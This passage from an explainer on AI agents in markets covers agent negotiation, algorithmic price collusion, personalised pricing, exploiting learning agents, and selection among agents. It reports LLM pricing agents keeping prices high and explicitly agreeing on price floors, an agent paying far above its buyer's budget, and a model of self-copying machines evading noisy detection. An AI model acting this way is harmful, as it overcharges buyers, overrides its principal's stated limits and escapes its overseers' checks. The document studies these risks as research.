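According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the participants. Such losses are a form of misdirection, and a more skilful negotiator wouldn't prevent them. If both agents have misjudged what their principals like, they can agree to a swap that leaves each person with a worse book.

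Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Someone who wants a better deal may therefore gain more by paying for a better model than by writing better instructions, which could disadvantage people who can't afford one. But participants were trading books they had already decided to give away, so they had less reason to watch their agents closely than they would when buying something expensive.

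Agents can also ignore information they do have. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900. That was $100 below the list price but $400 over the buyer's budget. If the phone was worth at most $500 to the buyer, the buyer would have been better off not buying it.

### Compared with people bargaining for themselves

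*Choose Your Agent* (February 2026) comes closest to measuring how agents change the gains of real people, because it includes a comparison without AI. In its experiment, 243 people bargained in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours, which were worth different amounts to different players. A player could propose a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately decided whether to accept. If both accepted, one was chosen at random to make the trade. The game ended after nine turns, and players kept whatever they had gained.

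Everyone played three games, with a different kind of help available in each. An advisor suggested a move, a coach commented on the player's own idea, and a delegate acted on the player's behalf. All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extra instructions for this game. Players chose on each turn whether to use the help.

Of the three kinds of help, only access to the delegate significantly increased the group's total gain. *Choose Your Agent* also found that players who weren't using an agent gained 21.6% more surplus when others delegated. The agents' proposals created more joint value than people's own proposals did, and nobody had to accept a trade that left them worse off, so an agent that found good trades for its principal also created opportunities for everyone else. In other settings, covered in a later section, people without a good agent lose out.

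The benefit to the people who delegated is less certain. The study estimates the effect of having access to a delegate, then adjusts for players who had access but didn't use it. The adjusted gain is about 1.5 times the unadjusted one, but the study calls it only suggestive.

People didn't prefer the kind of help that served them best. 44% said they preferred the advisor, and only 19% the delegate. Players with an advisor often changed or ignored its suggestions, and their trades became more like the ones people made without help. These results might be a reason to let agents act alone, but people may also value control for its own sake, especially when they don't know whether an agent is good. The experiment used chips with known values, so the agent could not misunderstand what players wanted.

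Agents don't always increase the total surplus. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, groups of language models and groups of people achieved about the same total, although they traded differently. The agents in *Choose Your Agent* did better than human traders when playing among themselves, though extra instructions for the game may explain part of the difference. Agents also seem to do well against people in harder negotiations. *PieArena* (2026) tested agents on negotiation cases from business schools, and the best reached the level of MBA students.

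None of these comparisons shows erosion relative to people bargaining for themselves, and the best of them shows a gain. But the players in *Choose Your Agent* all had access to the same agent and could not replace it with a tougher one. The experiment therefore leaves out the step that drives the preference selection game, in which people see what cooperative agents offer and start looking for an agent that can take advantage of that cooperation.

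## Can pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement?

In the two-shop example, agents that compared prices for buyers pushed the price down to cost. But the example left out how a shop's pricing software might respond over time. If a shop's price cut today leads its rival to cut prices tomorrow, the first shop may do better by not cutting its price. Buyers' agents can then check every shop and find the same high price. Algorithmic collusion means that pricing software keeps prices above the competitive level without an agreement between its owners.

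### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose two sellers set their prices once a period. Each earns 10 if both charge a high price and 5 if they compete. A seller who undercuts the high price earns 18 until the other responds. Each seller keeps its price high as long as the other does, and competes permanently once either has undercut.

Undercutting then gains a seller 8 in the first period and costs it 5 in every later one. Let δ be the value of next period's profit as a share of this period's. It is lower if the seller is impatient or the market may not last. High prices hold if the later losses are worth at least as much as the gain:

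5δ + 5δ² + 5δ³ + … = 5δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 8.

This is true when δ is at least 8/13, or about 0.62.

The punishment can be temporary. If the sellers return to the high price after two periods of competition, the high price holds when δ is at least 0.86. A single period is too short, because it costs the undercutter at most 5.

Undercutting is more attractive when the other seller responds slowly. If the other seller took 10 periods to respond, the undercutter would earn 18 in each of them, and δ would have to be at least 0.95 to prevent undercutting. Software that checks rivals' prices every minute removes most of this delay. So public price lists, which help buyers' agents find the cheapest seller, also help sellers' agents detect price cuts.

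High prices can therefore be an equilibrium, but so can low ones, since a seller that expects its rival to compete in every period does best by competing too. Human cartels usually settle on the high price by talking, but pricing software would have to reach it some other way.

### How software gets there

Pricing agents can keep prices high without an agreement by learning to punish price cuts. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each seller's program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation, such as when both sellers charged $80 last time. It usually picks the price with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random. It then updates the score for the price it picked, using the profit it made and the profit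 it can expect from the new situation.

The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate. When one program cut its price, its rivals punished it for a limited period, and then prices gradually rose again. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of sellers, and when they added uncertainty.

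Prices can also stay high because the software hasn't explored enough. A program that tries a low price on a bad day may score it poorly and never try it again. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Abada and Lambin in which forcing programs to explore more pushed prices towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues found an extreme case when they simulated a market for identical goods. A learning rule called UCB favours prices it has tried less often and doesn't calculate how a rival will respond. Yet when two copies competed, the price stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed.

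Buyers pay too much whether prices are high because the agents explored poorly or because each agent would punish a rival's price cut. A high price that comes from poor exploration is a mistake, and a seller with better software could profit by undercutting it. But if the rival would punish the cut, a seller with better software may still find that undercutting is unprofitable.

Some pricing rules can keep prices high without learning. Suppose one of the two shops in the earlier example uses software that instantly matches the other's price, and customers split evenly between them. At $80, each shop sells to 100 people and earns $2,000. If the other shop cuts its price to $79, the matching shop does too, and each sells to 105 people and earns $1,995. The cut wins no customers from the rival and lowers profit, so the price stays at $80. Buyers keep $2,000 in total instead of the $8,000 they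 would keep if competition drove the price to $60.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites two studies of real markets that fit this account. Brown and MacKay showed that when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology, all sellers' prices rise. Musolff found signs of tacit collusion in how Amazon sellers reprice.

### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between what they charged and what they paid for fuel. Nobody had published a list of the stations that adopted the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour that suggested a station had started using it. Most of these changes happened around 2017.

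According to the working paper by Assad and her co-authors, adopting pricing software raised margins by 9%, but only at fuel stations with competitors. In areas with two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. If the margin was 10 cents a litre, a 28% rise would cost drivers another 2.8 cents a litre.

Margins can rise for other reasons. For example, a station might buy the software because demand in its area is growing, and would have earned more anyway. To address this, the researchers used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at one station. A headquarters could still have made other changes at the same time. But if the software had just predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations without competitors and stations that were the only adopters in their area.

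The study is the strongest evidence here that algorithmic pricing has cost real buyers money. It compares stations that use the software with stations that don't, which is close to a no-agent baseline, whereas most of the simulations compare prices with a theoretical competitive level. It can't show whether the software learned to punish price cuts or just reacted to them quickly. Petrol is also a favourable case for collusion because the products are nearly identical, stations have few local rivals, and everyone can see the prices.

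### Language models as sellers

Q-learning takes a long time to train, and competitors can exploit it. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests whether language models, which need no such training, would also keep prices high. Two GPT-4 agents each set a price in 300 successive periods. Each saw the prices from the last 100 periods and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating or retaliating. The agents couldn't message each other.

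Each unit cost $1 to make. The competitive price was $1.47, which is above cost because the products differed slightly, and a monopolist owning both sellers would have charged $1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices ended above the competitive level with both. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, the average price was $1.69. When the instructions instead warned against undermining profitability, prices were higher still, and profits came close to a monopolist's. A shop owner could therefore raise prices for everyone with an instruction that sounds like ordinary business advice.

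To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price was about 4 cents higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The agents' written plans therefore affect their prices, but the effect is small compared with the gap of 22 cents or more between those prices and the competitive price.

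In the repeated game, less patient sellers should compete harder. But telling the agents that profit now is better than profit later hardly changed the average price, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. Calculations using δ may explain why high prices can last, but they are a poor guide to how a language model will respond to a particular instruction.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to higher prices. The average price was $1.79. If both sellers always charged this much, consumer surplus would be about 40% lower than at the competitive price, according to the experiment's demand formula. The sellers would collect a little over 70% of what buyers lost, and the rest would go to no one because some people would stop buying.

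Agents that can talk to each other collude more openly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". A forum post, *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, reports similar behaviour in a simulated auction, where agents with an optional chat channel set price floors and took turns making profitable trades.

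These agents made an agreement, even if their owners didn't. When Anthropic removed the direct channels between them, they still used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic classifies this behaviour as collusion, though matching prices alone don't prove it, since competing sellers of identical goods would also end up charging the same price.

Details that seem unrelated to competition can affect the result. Neves and Bussmann (2026), researchers at Brazil's competition authority, found that a simulated market with two sellers had different outcomes in English and Portuguese. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), two sellers shared an instruction that started out empty, and an automated procedure made collusion stable by revising it after each round of simulated markets. A company that sells one pricing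 tool to many shops might produce the same effect just by improving the tool's instructions.

Evidence from real markets is harder to find. Delta uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, but Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, say that such uses are too recent for large-scale public data to exist. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Adams and colleagues in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. This fits the experiments, but it doesn't show collusion, because the software may just help each firm learn how much its customers will pay.

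### What might break collusion

Slow learning by pricing software can keep prices above the competitive level for a long time. Most of the standard learning programs that Bichler and colleagues tested eventually brought prices close to cost, but this typically took about 600,000 periods in markets where none of them used rivals' prices to learn. If prices changed every hour, that would be 68 years, and buyers would overpay for much of that time. Critics of the early simulations doubted that sellers would wait for software to learn to collude, but that objection doesn't apply to language models, which reach high prices within a few hundred periods.

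The sellers in most experiments are also unusually similar. Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when they differ, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one told to focus on the short term | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
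| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most kinds of difference between the agents reduced prices, which may help explain why margins at German petrol stations didn't rise when only one of two stations used the software. Keppo and colleagues also see the result for differences in data as support for the theory behind the US government's case against RealPage, which a later section discusses. But a difference in model size had almost no effect, and adding a third seller raised prices.

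Lee tested models from four companies in markets with four sellers. For each mix of models, he ran 20 markets of 200 periods in which the sellers couldn't communicate. When all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, they earned 79% of the extra profit that a monopolist could make compared with competition. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite they earned 72%, and with a DeepSeek model 24%. With GPT-5 nano they earned none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, which left buyers worse off than a monopolist would have.

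Mixing models didn't reduce collusion on average. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets using the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller for each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may behave differently. But his results are a reason to doubt that five sellers, or four different software suppliers, are enough to protect buyers.

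Prices in mixed markets can stay high because one agent leads and the others follow. Gemini started with the highest price, and the others settled a few cents below it. After that, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts, so it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek even though it did the most to keep prices high. The larger model led in the same way in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. Bichler and colleagues also found markets in which one agent kept returning to a high price while another undercut it by just enough to win the customers. A follower in these markets can benefit from high prices without appearing to raise them.

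High profits should also attract new sellers. Garra (2026, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*) repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment using DeepSeek-V3.1 and found weaker collusion. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of the runs with the instructions that had produced near-monopoly profits from GPT-4, but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the other instructions, the average price was below the competitive level.

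Garra then tried three remedies. Warning the agents in their instructions reduced prices but didn't end the problem. Deducting the damages a seller could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding another active seller, a "random entrant", worked best and pushed prices below the competitive level for that larger market. But the entrant wasn't a third profit-seeking language model. A real newcomer might buy the same pricing software as everyone else and find that it earns more by charging the same high price than by undercutting it.

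Simulated markets also leave out much of what sellers deal with, such as new products and changing costs. Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and, in another test, gave one seller a better product. Prices stayed above the competitive level in both cases, but the changes in demand were small. The simulations are good evidence that ordinary instructions can lead to high prices in simple, stable markets, but they can't show how often this happens in complex, changing ones.

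### Rewarding sellers who cut prices

An online marketplace decides which sellers its shoppers see, so it can make undercutting more profitable. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules that let more shoppers see sellers who cut their prices.

In the repeated game, suppose the marketplace sends so many customers to the cheaper seller that undercutting earns 26 instead of 18. The high price then holds only if δ is at least 16/21, or about 0.76. This helps customers only a little, because a seller that can change its price every day will value tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's.

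A lasting reward for undercutting is more effective at bringing prices down. When the two sellers compete, they earn 10 a period between them. Suppose the marketplace sends every customer to the seller that cut its price first, for as long as that seller keeps its price low. That seller then earns the whole 10, the same as it earned at the high price. Its rival can no longer punish it, so it gains by undercutting whenever δ is below 1.

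In Johnson and colleagues' theoretical model, even simple steering rules can greatly benefit buyers when sellers collude. In their simulations with Q-learning sellers, steering could benefit both buyers and the marketplace, but sometimes only with rules that took past prices into account and treated sellers unequally. Keppo and colleagues point out that language-model agents pose different problems from Q-learning, so the rules need testing with them too. Steering also has a drawback when products differ, because shoppers may not see the one that would suit them best.

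Shoppers' own agents could in principle reward price cuts in the same way. But once a rival matches the lower price, an agent gains nothing for its user by staying with the seller who cut first. Staying would lead to lower prices for all buyers later on, and a marketplace that handles all their purchases has more reason to consider this than an agent working for one of them.

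## What happens to people who face an agent without a good one of their own?

In the shops described so far, everyone paid the same price. A seller whose software predicts what each person would pay can charge different people different prices, and a customer who sees only her own price can't tell whether others are paying less.

### A price for each person

Suppose a seller has three customers, who value a good at $100, $80 and $60, and each unit costs the seller $50. If everyone has to pay the same price, the seller makes the most profit by charging $80. It sells two units and makes $60, compared with $50 at a price of $100 and $30 at a price of $60. But if the seller's software knows how much each customer would pay, the seller can charge each one exactly that amount.

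| | One price of $80 | Personal prices |
|---|---|---|
| Customer with a value of $100 | keeps $20 | pays $100, keeps $0 |
| Customer with a value of $80 | keeps $0 | pays $80, keeps $0 |
| Customer with a value of $60 | doesn't buy | pays $60, keeps $0 |
| Seller keeps | $60 | $90 |
| Total | $80 | $90 |

Total surplus rises by $10 because the third customer now buys the good. The seller keeps that $10, as well as the $20 that the first customer used to keep.

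Less precise information can help people who would otherwise be priced out. Suppose a fourth customer values the good at $65, and she and the $60 customer are students. The best single price is still $80. A seller that can recognise students, but can't tell how much each one would pay, charges them $60. The fourth customer then pays $5 less than the good is worth to her, and nobody is charged more than before.

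If ten students each valued the good at $60, the seller's best single price would already be $60. Recognising students would then let it charge the other two customers $80, so each would lose $20 and nobody new would buy. *Personalised Pricing* (2025) explains that price discrimination can increase total welfare only if it reaches many people who were not buying before. It adds that sellers generally gain more at consumers' expense as prices become more personal. The people most likely to lose are those who would pay the most, according to *Does everyone have a price?* (2025). They aren't always rich. Someone may pay more for a taxi because she urgently needs one.

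Personal prices can also increase competition. Suppose two shops each pay $50 for similar goods. Half the customers prefer one shop and half prefer the other, and the extra amount they would pay to use their preferred shop ranges evenly from $0 to $20. If each shop has a single price, both charge $70, because a shop that cut its price to attract the other's customers would also have to charge its own customers less. With personal prices, each shop can offer the other's customers a price as low as $50. A customer's preferred shop can then charge her at most $50 plus the extra she would pay to use it. Prices average $60, and nobody pays more than $70.

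Shops compete less on price if their software makes the same predictions. Suppose each shop's program has a 20% chance of underestimating what a customer will pay and offering her a low price. She has a 36% chance of getting at least one low offer if the programs' mistakes are independent, but only a 20% chance if the programs are identical. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) proves that, in a model with two firms, consumer welfare falls as the firms' algorithms become more alike.

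### Exploiting an agent that learns

A seller can also exploit a buyer's agent without knowing how much the buyer would pay. Software that buys the same thing repeatedly, such as an advertiser's bidding program, often learns from its results. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines such a program's regret after n rounds as

regret = (total from the best fixed choice − program's total) / n.

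The best fixed choice is the one that would have earned the most if the program had made it every time. A no-regret program is one whose regret approaches zero as n grows, whatever the seller does.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) showed how a seller can get around this protection. The method works against "mean-based" programs, which rarely choose an option whose total past payoff is well below the best option's. Many standard learning programs are mean-based.

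In their example, scaled here to dollars and 600 rounds, the item is worth $25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, $50 in a quarter and $100 in a quarter. The seller gives it away for 300 rounds and then charges $100. For each of the three values, the program keeps a running total of what buying would have earned over all the rounds so far:

| Value of the item | After 300 free rounds | After 100 rounds at $100 | After 200 more |
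|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| $50 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| $25 | $7,500 | $0 | program has stopped buying |

When the item is worth $50, the program keeps paying $100 for it until the end, because the early gains still outweigh the losses. It finishes no worse off than if it had never bought at that value, so it has no regret. It would have done much better by stopping after round 300, but regret is measured only against choices that never change. Braverman and colleagues point out that a program also can't easily determine whether a high price is permanent.

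The seller earns about $20,000, compared with $15,000 from the best constant price. The buyer keeps $7,500, as much as she would at a constant price of $50, so this simple version doesn't necessarily hurt her. But with a more elaborate version, the seller can collect almost all of the $30,000 the items are worth to her.

Braverman and colleagues designed a better program, which also compares its results with what it would have earned by acting as if the item were worth less. In the example, it would learn to stop buying items worth $50 when it stopped buying those worth $25. Against this program, the seller can earn no more in the long run than by charging the best constant price. A program that never bids more than an item is worth also limits the seller's gains, although the seller in the example can still earn $17,500.

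Hartline describes a more general protection called no swap regret. For each choice it made, the program checks whether a different choice would have done better in those same rounds. In simple repeated games, an opponent gains nothing in the long run by manipulating such a program. But the protection can take a long time to work, and games with private information require a stronger version. Even then, it protects the buyer only from manipulation, and a seller without competitors can still charge a monopoly price.

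The scheme is more realistic for some purchases than others. An agent that buys one fridge for a family has no running total for a seller to exploit. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most advertisers' bids on Microsoft's search engine Bing are consistent with no-regret learning, which shows that suitable targets exist but not that any seller has exploited them. The seller also has to know how the program learns, and a competitor could undercut the later prices.

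### Misleading your own agent

Someone who understands how agents learn can have an advantage even if everyone uses the same agent. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so people who bid for themselves have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that people do have a reason to misstate it when learning agents bid for them in a long series of auctions.

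Suppose an item is worth $40 to one user and $50 to another. If both tell their agents the truth, the second user wins. But if the first user tells her agent it is worth $100, the agent learns to win nearly every auction and pays about $27 on average. The other agent loses no matter what it bids, so it never learns to bid its full $50. The first user gains about $13 per auction, while the honest user gets nothing. $10 of surplus is lost because the item goes to the person who values it less.

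Kolumbus and Nisan find that in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, users of common learning agents do best by telling their agents the truth. Sellers can also lose when users mislead their agents. In a simulated auction of two advertising slots, the seller received 31% of the total value when both users were truthful, but 11% in the equilibrium where one exaggerated and the other understated.

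When all users mislead their agents, they can all end up worse off. Kolumbus and Nisan's *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) studies firms that choose how much to produce, like the two in the earlier example of strategic delegation. Their goods cost $40 a unit to make, but each owner would tell her agent that they cost $28. Each firm's profit would fall from $400 to $288, as it did when owners rewarded managers for sales, and customers would again gain from lower prices. In some other games, misleading the agents makes no difference in equilibrium or leaves both users better off.

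### Different prices for the same groceries

In September 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, tested whether the grocery platform Instacart showed customers different prices. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 volunteers took part in five tests. In each test, volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop to their online baskets at the same time and took screenshots. The researchers discarded incomplete and incorrect submissions and analysed the remaining 193.

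They found more than one price for 74% of the items, and the highest price for those items averaged 13% above the lowest. Totals for identical baskets varied by about 7%. At a Safeway in Seattle, for example, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, and only 8% of the volunteers saw the lowest total. Some people also saw the same sale price next to different "original" prices, so the same offer looked like a bigger discount to some than to others.

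Instacart replied that it assigned customers to prices at random, without using personal or demographic data, and that most customers saw the standard price. It said only ten retailers ran such tests, but brands advertising on the platform might use data on people's behaviour when offering discounts. The results fit random assignment, because the researchers found no meaningful link between prices and volunteers' age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart. The tests therefore show that people saw different prices, but not that software had worked out what each person would pay.

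The researchers also estimated that the differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. They applied the 7% gap to a year's groceries, so this is the difference between always getting the most expensive basket and always getting the cheapest. If Instacart assigns prices at random, few families would get the most expensive basket every time.

It is also unclear whether customers lost money overall, since the tests didn't measure what everyone would have paid at a single price. Even sales data from before and after a firm starts charging customers different prices may not be enough to tell. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) works out the range of changes in consumer surplus consistent with such data, assuming the firm sets prices to maximise revenue.

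Instacart ended the programme in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and a later section covers the legal aftermath. The programme was meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay, so its largest effect may have been on the prices shops later charged everyone. The volunteers' screenshots couldn't capture that effect.

### Fares and pay at Uber

Uber's software sets both what a passenger pays and what a driver earns. In the UK, fares used to depend on distance and time, and Uber kept 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which lets the fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) points out that the system has access to both figures, while the passenger and the driver each see only one.

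In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied over 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024, using records that the drivers had a legal right to request from the company.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
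| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber keeps per hour of trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures account for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel. Of the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Passengers now pay more per trip, according to the University of Oxford (2025).

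Uber's average share of each fare stayed the same, but it took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips. For example, if it keeps 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare, its average share per trip is 25%, but it keeps £15.50 of the £50 total, or 31%.

The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that Uber did "not recognise the figures" and called some of the claims "totally false". Uber said that its average weekly share had been stable for several years and that drivers could see what they would earn before accepting a trip. The stable average is consistent with the study's figures, but Uber could still be keeping more money.

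These drivers earned less after the change, but the records don't show that dynamic pricing was the cause. Pay fell by 14% with waiting time included and by only 3% without it, so longer waits probably explain most of the drop. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited too many people, which would cause congestion even without a new pricing system. The records also lack fares for the year before the change, so the comparison of what Uber kept uses data from 2020 to early 2022, a period that includes the pandemic.

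The drivers had volunteered through Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that campaigns for gig workers and, according to the BBC, commissioned the study. Drivers who sign up with such a group may have had worse experiences than others. *FairFare* (2025), a similar project with 45 American drivers, found that passengers paid $24.71 on average and drivers received $13.60 before tips. It reports averages for the whole period from 2017 to 2024, so it can't show the effect of a change in pricing.

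### Would it help to give everyone an agent?

An agent that compared prices across accounts could have found the cheaper groceries. In the example with three customers, agents that hid how much their users were willing to pay could force the seller back to a single price of $80. Total surplus would fall by $10, but customers would regain their $20.

The seller could respond by offering a personal price $1 below a customer's value to anyone who shares their data. The $80 and $60 customers keep nothing at the single price, so their agents should accept $79 and $59. Only the $100 customer is still hiding her value, so the seller raises the ordinary price to $100, and her agent does best by accepting $99. Each agent has made the best choice for its user, but together the customers keep $3 instead of $20.

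Agents also know a lot about their users. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warns that agents could make it easier for companies to set prices using personal data. This is a prediction, but the risk is the same as in bargaining, where an agent can cost its user money by revealing her price limit.

Personal pricing also makes it more costly not to have an agent. When half the customers in the earlier two-shop example used agents, the others paid less too, because the shops couldn't tell who was comparing prices. If the shops could tell, they would charge agent users $60 and everyone else $80.

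Even if everyone had an agent, people with weaker ones could still be worse off. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices. These differences can be hard to notice. When prices are steady, a mean-based program and a more resistant one learn to make the same purchases, so a user might discover the weakness only after a seller had exploited it. But software is easy to copy, so giving everyone a resistant program could be much easier than giving everyone a good lawyer or broker.

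*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a marketplace owner facing several sellers with learning agents can sometimes manipulate the agents as a group, even if each agent has no swap regret. Collina and colleagues construct agents that prevent this when all the sellers use them, but these agents have to compute an equilibrium in every round. They also prove that no fast method can provide this protection in every game unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

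The agents could avoid the problem by sharing secret random numbers to coordinate their choices. But competing sellers may not trust each other enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what competitors can share. Simpler markets are easier to protect. In repeated auctions of a single item, for example, Braverman and colleagues' resistant program still works with several buyers, as long as they all use it.

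## Could competition drive out the agents that serve people?

People drop agents that disappoint them and recommend agents they like, and suppliers make more copies of whatever sells. Over many rounds of this process, which biologists call selection, the agents that spread fastest come to make up most of those in use, whether or not they serve anyone well.

Suppose one agent in a million is a variant that copies itself 1% faster per round than the others. After t rounds, the ratio of variants to other agents is

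0.000001 × 1.01ᵗ.

| Rounds | Variant's share of all agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 500 | 0.01% |
| 927 | 1% |
| 1,390 | 50% |
| 1,850 | 99% |

The variant makes up more than half of the population after about 1,390 rounds, which is nearly four years if a round takes a day and about two months if it takes an hour. For the first 900 rounds, it is so rare that people could easily overlook it.

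Competition can help people if agents spread because they save their users money, since better agents then replace worse ones. But an agent can also spread because it flatters its users, or because advertisers pay to make it free. Users may not notice that an agent is serving them worse. In Project Deal, participants rated the weaker model's deals just as fair as the stronger model's.

### Machines that make machines

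In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether market prices would keep useful machines ahead of machines that mainly copy themselves. Their model economy has three goods: hardware, electricity and a consumption good, which stands for everything people want. Firms use hardware and electricity to produce output, and each unit of output can become a new machine or a consumption good. The electricity supply is fixed, and machines need replacing every round.

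For example, suppose there are 100 units of electricity and

output = 400 × machines / (machines + 100).

| Machines | Output | Used to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines. Beyond that, an extra machine adds less output than it takes to replace it.

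In the model, each machine first makes copies of itself, up to a number h set in its software, and then uses its remaining capacity to make consumption goods. The copies inherit the software. With 100 machines, each produces two units, so the best machine for people has h = 1 and makes one copy and one consumption good. A variant with h = 1.1 makes 1.1 copies and 0.9 consumption goods on average. Firms still control how much electricity each machine gets, so they can unplug it.

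If buyers can read the software perfectly, each kind of machine has its own price. Suppose a useful machine, a unit of electricity and a consumption good each cost $1. A firm that runs a useful machine spends $2 on the machine and its electricity, earns $2 by selling the copy and the consumption good it makes, and breaks even. If nobody will pay for the variant's copies, a firm that runs the variant earns 90 cents and spends $1 on electricity. The firm loses money even if it got the variant for free, so it unplugs the machine, and the variant dies out.

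The first welfare theorem therefore holds, and the efficient outcome can persist when variants appear, but only if the price of the variants falls. Ely and Szentes point out that if every machine sold for $1, firms would earn as much from the variant as from the useful machine, and the variant would spread.

If buyers can't tell machines apart, every machine has the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. The variant then grows by 10% a round. Ely and Szentes prove that in the only stable equilibrium for this case, machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

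In equilibrium, each machine in this economy makes exactly one replacement. Either its software stops at one copy and leaves the rest of the machine's output for people, or the software would make more copies but the machine has only enough electricity for one. In the example's second outcome, 300 machines each produce a single unit and use it to copy themselves. No variant can copy itself faster, because no output is left to divert. People own all the firms and electricity but earn nothing from either.

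### Why small flaws escape the market

In practice, people can usually observe something about what a machine does. Ely and Szentes therefore let buyers see a noisy measurement of how many copies a machine has made. In the model, even very accurate measurements don't work nearly as well as perfect ones.

Suppose the measurement can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and errors become steadily rarer as they get larger. A useful machine makes one copy, so its measurement never exceeds 1.1. Any machine with a higher measurement must be a variant, and firms destroy its copies. The variant's growth per round is the number of copies it makes multiplied by its chance of escaping detection.

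| Extra copies the variant makes | Chance of detection | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | −45% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8% |
| 2% | 2% | about 0% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.1% |

Very greedy variants become less common, while slightly greedy ones spread. Halving a variant's greed halves its copying advantage but cuts its chance of detection to a quarter, so if the variant's greed is small enough, the advantage is larger than the penalty from detection.

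The general formula for the growth factor is

h × G(1 + a − h),

where a is the largest possible error and G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. At h = 1, this factor rises at a rate of 1 − g(a), where g(a) is the probability density of the largest error. Ely and Szentes assume that the density falls smoothly to zero at the limit, so the rate is 1. The first tiny amount of extra copying therefore brings its full advantage and almost no penalty. However accurate the measurement, some variant can invade the efficient economy, and zero consumption is again the only stable equilibrium.

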